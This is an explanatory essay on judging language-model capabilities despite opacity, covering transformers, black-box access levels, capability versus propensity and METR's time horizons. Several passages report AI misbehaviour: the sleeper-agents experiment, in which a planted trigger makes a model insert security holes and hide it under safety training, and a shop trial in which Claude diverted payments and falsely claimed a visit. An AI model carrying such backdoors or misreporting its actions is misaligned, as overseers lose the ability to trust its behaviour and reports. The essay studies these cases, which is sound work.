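# Can we judge what an AI system can do without understanding how it works?

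## What is opaque about a language model, and what it means to say it can do something

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents that write software or operate computers. Developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes rules for translating a sentence or finding a bug. Training adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions, and whatever method the model uses for a task is a by-product of that adjustment. Developers, governments and outside testers still have to judge what a model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Whether they can do so without knowing how the model works depends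 partly on facts about neural networks and partly on what people mean by "black box" and "can".

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The individual numbers mean little, but a word's position relative to other words reflects similarities of meaning and grammar, as Trott explains in an introduction to the subject. For the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one of Trott's examples, a good model assigns "Mary" a high probability as the next token.

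Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector works as a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. If x is the vector for one token, a layer makes two updates, leaving aside some rescaling:

x ← x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head (a layer has several) scores the current token and the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens to the current vector in those proportions. In the example, information about "Mary" has to reach the end of the sentence, and only attention can carry it there because the MLP handles one token at a time.

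The MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains a hidden layer of neurons. Neuron j takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function f to get a single number, aⱼ = f(wⱼ · x + bⱼ). It then adds aⱼvⱼ to the stream, where vⱼ is the neuron's own fixed vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Software around the model picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

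The numbers wⱼ, bⱼ and vⱼ, with their counterparts in the attention heads, are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. x and aⱼ are activations, which the network computes for each text. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, and each of its twelve layers produces 3,072 neuron activations for every token.

Anyone who holds the weights can see all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that no natural science has such good access to what it studies. The measurements are exact, the experiments repeat perfectly, and the experimenter can alter any part of the system at any time. Even with this access, people still lack an understanding of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David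 Marr between how a machine physically carries out a computation, which algorithm it follows, and what the computation is for. For a neural network, people know the first almost completely, as a long series of matrix multiplications, but often don't know the algorithm. Someone could print every multiplication that leads to "Mary" without learning whether the network identifies who is giving the drink or merely picks the name that has appeared once. Both methods produce "Mary" here, but they could produce different answers for a sentence with three names.

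A language model is opaque partly because the useful units of explanation are generally not single weights or neurons. Researchers call these units features, and many suspect that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) draws a comparison with biology, where scientists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

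Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it more strictly, counting an explanation only if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things really present in the network, traces the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and could turn out to be false. Few explanations of large models fully meet that standard, and two leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving practical problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully, but over the past year it has turned mostly to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability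 team priorities update* (2026).

### Three meanings of "black box"

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI systems work. The answer on the slide was that nobody does, because the systems are black boxes. Henry, an audience member, objected that this answer conflates being unable to look inside the systems with not yet fully understanding what people see there.

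The claim that we can't look inside a model is true of people who reach it only through a company's website or programming interface, but the company's own engineers can look inside, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights. The claim that we don't understand how the model works applies to all of these people. People also call a system a black box when its developer won't disclose the training data or design decisions. This is a separate issue, since a company can publish a model's weights without disclosing the data.

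A contract or a law can secure access, and a disclosure rule can reveal the data, but only research can supply understanding. Confusing these three problems leads to bad arguments. Trott quotes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. Open weights resolve the problem of access, but they don't supply understanding, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the firm's statement "massively against the scientific consensus".

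*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts the standard vocabulary for access to an AI system from software testing and extends it.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and study the outputs | Test sets, attacks by hand-written prompts |
| Grey-box | Also use some internals, such as token probabilities, or fine-tune through the developer's interface | Attacks guided by probabilities, further training |
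| White-box | Inspect and change all weights and activations | Attacks that calculate which change of input will do most damage, mechanistic interpretability |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on the data and on the developer's methods |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, but a developer can sell fine-tuning as a service without revealing the weights, so it fits better under grey-box. They also describe an arrangement in which an auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it, which gives nearly all the benefits of white-box access with less risk of theft. Outside-the-box access is independent of these levels, since an auditor might get either the documents or the weights without the other.

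### What a model did, what it can do and what it tends to do

A test records performance, which is what a model did with particular inputs under particular conditions. A capability is what the model can do if someone prompts, equips or trains it suitably. A propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Suppose a chatbot turns down a hundred requests for a phishing email. Its score is zero and it has a clear propensity to refuse, at least when people ask in that way, but the refusals don't show whether it can write one.

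Some researchers define capability more narrowly. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Capability in this sense is easy to measure, but the definition implies that a better prompt creates a new capability instead of uncovering an old one, and that a properly run test can never underestimate a model. Underestimating a model is one of safety testers' biggest worries, so the definition is too narrow for them.

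The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a fuller account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They reach this account by asking what is wrong with just giving the model a question and marking the answer.

A single correct answer may be luck, since a program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer any question correctly. To count as able to do something, a model therefore has to succeed over a range of questions. A model may also fail with one prompt and succeed with another, although its weights have not changed. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the prompt, the method of picking tokens and the other software around the network as background conditions, which an evaluator may vary.

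Coincidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin also give real cases. BERT, an early Google language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to study its causal reasoning.

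A model is "trying" to do X, and its output counts as an attempt at X, when being directed at X explains the output better than any alternative does. This doesn't imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin propose checking whether the output changes when something that matters to X changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" will change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model instructed to output 57 fails this check because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34. The evaluator discards every output that is not an attempt and grades the rest. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions.

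Propensity is how often a model attempts a task in ordinary use, and capability is how well its attempts turn out. The chatbot refused all hundred requests for phishing emails, so it made no attempts from which to judge its capability. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would change neither propensity nor capability. Harding and Sharadin describe a model behind such a filter as keeping its general ability but losing the ability in that deployment. This distinction matters if somebody later runs the model without the filter.

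Because the definition says "at least one set" of conditions, one good prompt can establish a capability, whereas lacking the capability means failing under every set of conditions, including those nobody has thought of. Behaviour is also not always enough to determine which explanation of an output is best. Harding and Sharadin accept that two processes with identical outputs are indistinguishable from outside, and that an evaluator may then have to look at the network's internal states and intervene on them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a notion of capability based on a model's internals, under which a model can add if it contains any circuit (a connected set of internal parts) that performs addition, even if that circuit is rarely active.

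How reliable a model has to be depends on what is at stake. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent try solves it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses as its measure of capability. At p = 0.05, the model fails 95 per cent of the time, but it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in fifty tries. A tax adviser with that success rate would be useless, but a tool for breaking into computers would be alarming, because an attacker can easily retry and see at once what worked. An average score doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. A model that attempts ten tasks four times each can score 60 per cent by solving six of them every time and the others never, or by solving nine of them on some attempts but none on all four. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around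 AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases by reporting both the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt and the share it solves at least once.

### Why a failed test need not mean a missing capability

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. In experiments, however, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about falling all along but lacked motor control.

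Removing the obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real gap in competence.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, with no reference to knowledge. Their simplest example, from experiments by Hu and Frank, concerns grammar. A tester can show a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask it to reply 1 or 2 for the better one, or can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to each sentence. Hu and Frank found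 that the two methods gave different results and that models often did better on the direct comparison. A model can thus answer the question wrongly and still favour "has" over "have" when it predicts text. Such a model lacks skill at answering questions about grammar, which is not the skill the test is meant to measure.

A test can mislead even without an unnecessary extra task. Millière and Rathkopf also point to limits on computation. A model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper. One process inside a network can also hide the effect of another. In small transformers that researchers trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a general method for adding had formed while memorised answers were still interfering with the outputs. A tester who saw only the outputs would have had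 little reason to suspect that the method existed.

This doesn't justify explaining away every failure. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden competence should explain what is blocking it and test the model with that obstacle removed. As with Nim, the result may count against the claim.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how to judge what a model can do. Some hold that if nobody can explain how a network produces its answers, nobody can assess its capabilities or its dangers. Others hold that behaviour is enough evidence if the testing is broad and determined. A third group holds that researchers can read the network itself by tracing concepts to the activations that carry them and the weights that compute them. These groups disagree on four questions: whether testing can show what a model cannot do, whether models behave the same in tests as in use, whether readings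 of a network are accurate and complete enough to rely on, and whether looking inside has ever changed a judgement about a model.

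## The case that opacity makes capabilities and dangers impossible to assess

Developers and outside testers run many tests on each new language model. Some critics reply that the results can't support a verdict on what the model can or can't do, because nobody knows how it works. Set out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained network has no design document. Nobody chose the methods it uses, so testers have no specification to check it against.
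2. Testers can try only a vanishing share of the inputs the model could receive.
3. Inferring from the inputs they tried to all the others requires a reason, and in engineering that reason comes from knowing the mechanism.
4. Nobody has that knowledge about a large language model.
5. Test results therefore don't justify claims about what the model can or cannot do.

Parts of this argument are older than language models. The computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra told a NATO conference in 1969 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A year later, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, he added that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box. A programmer who accepts this can read a program's source code and follow the reasoning, but a language model has no source code of that kind.

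### No design to check against

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, such as a video game in which a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Generative AI is "grown more than built", a phrase he takes from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for its growth but don't decide the details of what develops. Amodei calls their lack of understanding of how these systems work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

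In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They point out that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. The engineers wouldn't have put in a part without knowing what it did.

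Few people dispute this premise, but it proves less than it may seem to. Dijkstra complained that even fully documented programs have bugs. People also understand, and sometimes control, many things through general principles without knowing the details. Amodei's examples include economies and human brain development. Without a design document, we can't check a model against its specification, but whether we can check it in other ways depends on the remaining premises.

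### From tested inputs to untested ones

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts that are just twenty tokens long. A tester who had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of the rest are gibberish that nobody will type, but the sensible prompts and the odd ones an attacker might try are still far too numerous to test.

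Much simpler devices also have too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers still trust such circuits because they know that the circuit goes through the same few steps whatever the digits are, so one general argument covers every pair. A huge number of untested inputs is a problem only if nothing connects them with the tested ones, so the case depends mostly on the premise about inference.

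*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) supports that premise by comparing AI with older sciences. One theory of gravity explains both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, so physicists can use it to make predictions far outside the conditions in which they developed it. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that modern AI has instead advanced mostly through trial and measurement, with theory lagging behind. Even so, researchers have found regularities they can use without fully explaining them. More computing power tends to improve performance, models retrained on new data tend to forget the old, and language models sometimes reproduce their training text.

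The premise is therefore too strict. A well-established regularity is also a reason to expect more of the same, and people rely on such regularities to predict the effects of drugs and one another's behavior. But as Nguyen says, these predictions usually hold only in closely related settings, and with language models it is hard to tell which settings are closely related. A person who can do research-level mathematics can certainly compare two decimals, but Nguyen notes that AI systems have solved research-level problems and still asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An examiner's sense of which questions are alike comes from experience with people, so it can fail for a network that groups questions differently.

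*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can give identical answers throughout a test although one uses a general method and the other a shortcut. Their scores can't distinguish them, and their answers may diverge as soon as the inputs change. The survey cites the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Tests dated 2023 would not have revealed the 2024 behaviour, however many were run. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training the model against prompts designed to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better. Because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, the experiment shows that such a model can exist and can survive ordinary safety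 training, but not how often one would arise by accident.

Barez and colleagues also criticise behavioural tests for reasons that don't really depend on opacity. Even a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. Models reach the top of a benchmark's scale long before they master the broader skill it is meant to measure. A developer may update a model after release, so the published results describe an earlier version. These problems are serious, but testers can respond with secret questions, harder questions and repeated testing. They would face the same problems with a program if they understood every line of it but only tested it.

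### How much is missing

Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords that the black-box problem was solved, and made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023. The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. If the claim had been true, the argument from opacity would have failed because its fourth premise would have been false.

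Interpretability researchers rejected the claim at once. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work in the area, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carmack later said that he hadn't proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had told a US Senate forum the same thing, and he also conceded that it was untrue. *Lies and deception* (2024), an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no correction to either government.

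The retractions show that the problem was unsolved, but they don't show that researchers know nothing. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Yudkowsky and Soares put the field's understanding at less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's engineers had, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

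They also describe a case in which partial knowledge was enough to fix a mistake. In late 2024, many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Transluce, a research lab, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model got the question wrong, the summaries linked some of its strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same repair to a five-line program would have been trivial.

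People who don't know what caused a fault have trouble telling whether they have removed it. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) treats this as an ethical problem, arguing that nobody can repair a technology that doesn't work as intended unless they understand it. That is too sweeping, since developers often correct a model's behaviour by training it on better examples. But the sleeper-agents experiment shows the risk of correcting only the behaviour testers can see.

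*The Black Box Myth*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that people already know the essential reason a chatbot says what it says, which is that it responds to text by generating similar text. The article accepts, however, that the inner workings of the connected neurons are a black box. Knowing the general principle helps to explain the tone of a reply, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular model can find the flaw in a particular program.

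Testers also cannot assume that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are accurate. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025) that a model asked for its reasons produces words that are likely to follow such a question, and that nothing in its training forces them to be accurate. Her group has nevertheless found that models' explanations match their behaviour more closely than she expected.

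### "It can", "it cannot" and "it will not"

The argument's conclusion covers both claims that a system can do something and claims that it cannot, which are very different. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system can do a task if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, so the claim that it cannot is true only if it fails under all of them.

Opacity barely weakens the claim that a model can do something. If a model repeatedly breaks into a well-defended test server, it can break into that server, however it works inside. Harding and Sharadin's warning about coincidence and memorised answers still applies to claims about a general skill, such as arithmetic. But it gives little reason to worry less about dangerous skills, because a memorised attack works as well as an invented one.

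Showing that an AI system cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. If a tester tries a thousand prompts and sets of tools and all of them fail, the next one may still succeed. Without knowing the mechanism, the tester can estimate how likely that is only from past experience. Barez and colleagues therefore include proving that a capability is absent in their list of tasks that need mechanistic analysis.

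*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's report for the *New Yorker*, describes a trial in which Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small vending business in its office. The model directed payments to an account it had made up and gave discounts to anyone who invented a code. It also said it had visited the headquarters of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, in person, and gave the Simpsons' home address as the location. The trial proved that the model could make such mistakes, which was a good reason not to give it a real shop on the same terms. But the trial couldn't prove that the model was unable to run a shop with better instructions, or with software that checked its payments.

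A claim about propensity, that a model will not do something, has the same weakness as a claim that it cannot, since it covers every situation the model will meet. A company may want to say that its chatbot won't help anyone make a weapon, but Amodei points out that users have a huge number of possible ways to trick a model into dropping its refusals, and that developers can only find the ones that work in practice. Deceit is even harder to rule out, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. Amodei compares testing for it by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

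Looking inside a network may not settle these negative claims. Someone who finds the part that produces refusals hasn't ruled out another part that bypasses it. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations often identify one path to a behaviour without finding the others. Proving an absence would take something close to a complete account of the network, or at least a proof that covers the parts nobody has explained. For now, partial readings, like tests, can show that a capability is present but can't prove that it is absent.

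### Unassessable, or assessable with a wide margin of error

Read strictly, the conclusion is that tests never justify claims about a model's capabilities. That is false for "it can". For "it cannot", it would be true only if failed tests gave no information at all, and a small calculation shows what this would require. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have a capability, and the model then fails every test. Let q be the probability that a model with the capability would fail them all anyway, and assume that a model without it is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability is now

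q / (1 + q).

If q is 1, the probability is still one half and the tests were uninformative. If q is 0.1, the probability drops to 9 per cent. Opacity makes q hard to estimate, though it doesn't make q equal to 1. A tester who can say only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9 gets a probability between 9 and 47 per cent. Better prompts, tools and training can lower q, and the probability with it.

This supports the weaker conclusion that people can assess what a model cannot do, but with a wide margin of error. Most of the argument's well-known proponents claim no more than that. Amodei writes that developers "struggle to rule out" harmful behaviour, and describes progress in interpretability as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues call behavioural tests essential in practice, and warn that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

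How much the margin of error matters depends on how the model is used. A wrong guess about whether a chatbot can write a decent limerick does no harm. Amodei says that businesses keep models out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully limit their errors and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so opacity alone can prevent a model from being used.

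Opacity also makes danger hard to prove. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he knew of no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world use, partly because researchers couldn't catch a model thinking about it. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and Amodei sympathised with both groups. Even a visible harmful act could come from either a hidden aim or a mistake, and the two call for different remedies. So people can't conclude that a model is dangerous just because it is opaque, or that it is safe just because it passed its tests. Anyone who wants to halt a release because a model is opaque also needs a view about how much risk is acceptable and who should have to produce the evidence.

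Lewis-Kraus reports that Pavlick divides the public into "fanboys", who think that language models are intelligent and perhaps conscious, and "curmudgeons", who see a parlour trick. She suggests that it is OK "to not know". She told Quanta Magazine that people have a recipe for making language models but don't understand the chemistry, much as a baker can learn what happens when bananas replace the eggs without being able to say why. They can't offer guarantees, or even predict what a model will do without running it. But she thinks that words such as "understanding" will break up into narrower, more precise ideas, and that how good a model has to be depends on why someone is asking.

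Her agnosticism is mostly about whether models think or understand, and it seems right there, since we can find out whether a model can translate a contract without settling that question. It is less helpful to an official who must decide this month whether a company may release a model, because waiting also has drawbacks. A UK parliamentary committee faced a similar problem in May 2024. According to Wired-Gov, it called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI. Contrary to the argument from opacity, the committee concluded that if nobody can inspect a model's chain of reasoning, its outputs need stronger testing.

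## The case that behaviour is evidence enough

The committee's remedy works only if tests can justify trust in a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, gives a reason to think they can. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Few people can explain how their eyes work, but someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there.

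### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science faced this problem with computer simulations before language models existed. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take this to mean that the person can't access every step or can't check them all. A programmer who knows the hardware could account for every step of a tiny program that prints "hello world". Most scientific computations have far too many steps for that, so if justification required checking each one, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their computed results.

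Durán and Formanek drop the requirement. They argue that researchers may believe a simulation's results if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four such grounds: verification and validation (checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world), robustness analysis (seeing whether a result survives changes in the assumptions), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In 2021 Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI, arguing that an algorithm deserves belief if it "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". Doboszewski and Elder quote this phrase with approval in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general.

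Doboszewski and Elder examine a hard case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world to photograph black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and nobody can observe a black hole up close to see which image is right. Analysis also lags years behind observation, which makes fast machine-learning methods attractive. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable even here, provided that other methods independently check its results, and see little need to make the method interpretable where such checks exist.

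Only some uses of a language model meet the same condition. Users can run a program that the model wrote or look up a court case that it cited, and over time they build up a record of checked answers. Nobody can build such a record for forecasts about the next century or for a model's claim that it is hiding nothing.

Language models also have fewer of the four grounds than simulations do. A climate simulation starts from equations that physicists already trust, so experts can check the simulation against them and explain why it should work. A language model has no such specification, which leaves mainly robustness tests and the track record. A track record is always for some kind of task, and the same process can be reliable under one description of the task and unreliable under another. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of arithmetic questions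 right but only 60 per cent of questions that compare decimals. The next decimal comparison is also an arithmetic question, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which percentage to use.

### Medicines and minds

People already trust many things because they have worked in the past, without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Regulators still approve drugs without a known mechanism if trials show that they work. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and compare the results, which requires no theory of how the drug works.

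Thalidomide shows that behavioural evidence can be enough to condemn a drug, but can come too late to prevent harm. Its maker sold it from 1957 as a safe sedative without having established that it was safe in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Doctors discovered the harm in 1961 by noticing these defects, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, although researchers didn't find the protein through which it acts until 2010.

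Regulators approve a drug for a stated use, dose and group of patients, then watch for side effects. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable stated use, since people use it for whatever they like. Unlike a drug, a language model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested.

Comparing AI systems with human minds avoids the first difficulty, because people are general-purpose too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made this comparison at an event in Geneva, in remarks quoted by Tech Policy Press. He said that nobody understands people's brains neuron by neuron, yet we know that people can follow rules and we can ask them for their reasons. Airlines hire pilots and hospitals hire surgeons on their qualifications and records, without scanning their brains.

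But a driving test can be short only because examiners know which skills go together in people. Someone who can park and join a motorway can almost certainly also tell a child from a traffic cone, so the examiner doesn't check. Nguyen's example of the two decimals showed that this kind of inference is unsafe for a language model. Anyone who wants to rely on behaviour alone can instead measure which tasks go together. The best-known method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

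### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then tries each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct their scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time t:

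p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The fit chooses the two numbers h and b that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the formula gives one half whatever b is, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an imaginary agent with a horizon of two hours and b = 1, and a successor whose horizon is twice as long:

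| Human time for the task | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 11% |

The first agent's 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knew the code might need much less.

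In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it and reached about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that much too low. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned that the estimate was "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

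The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra notes that, of the 19 software-engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. A task is most useful for estimating the horizon when the agent has about an even chance of solving it. In the formula above, the information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.02 when the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time. About thirteen such easy tasks therefore provide as much information as one that the agent solves half the time.

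Long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to give to people. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that none of the suite's tasks was longer than 30 hours. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

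The trend in METR's time horizons is steadier than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, a possible bias that remains untested.

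The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

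Two METR publications from November 2026 show what evaluators do once the tasks run out. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model cheaply and information from Anthropic. The full title of the other publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. For example, it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above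 the bar" in a year.

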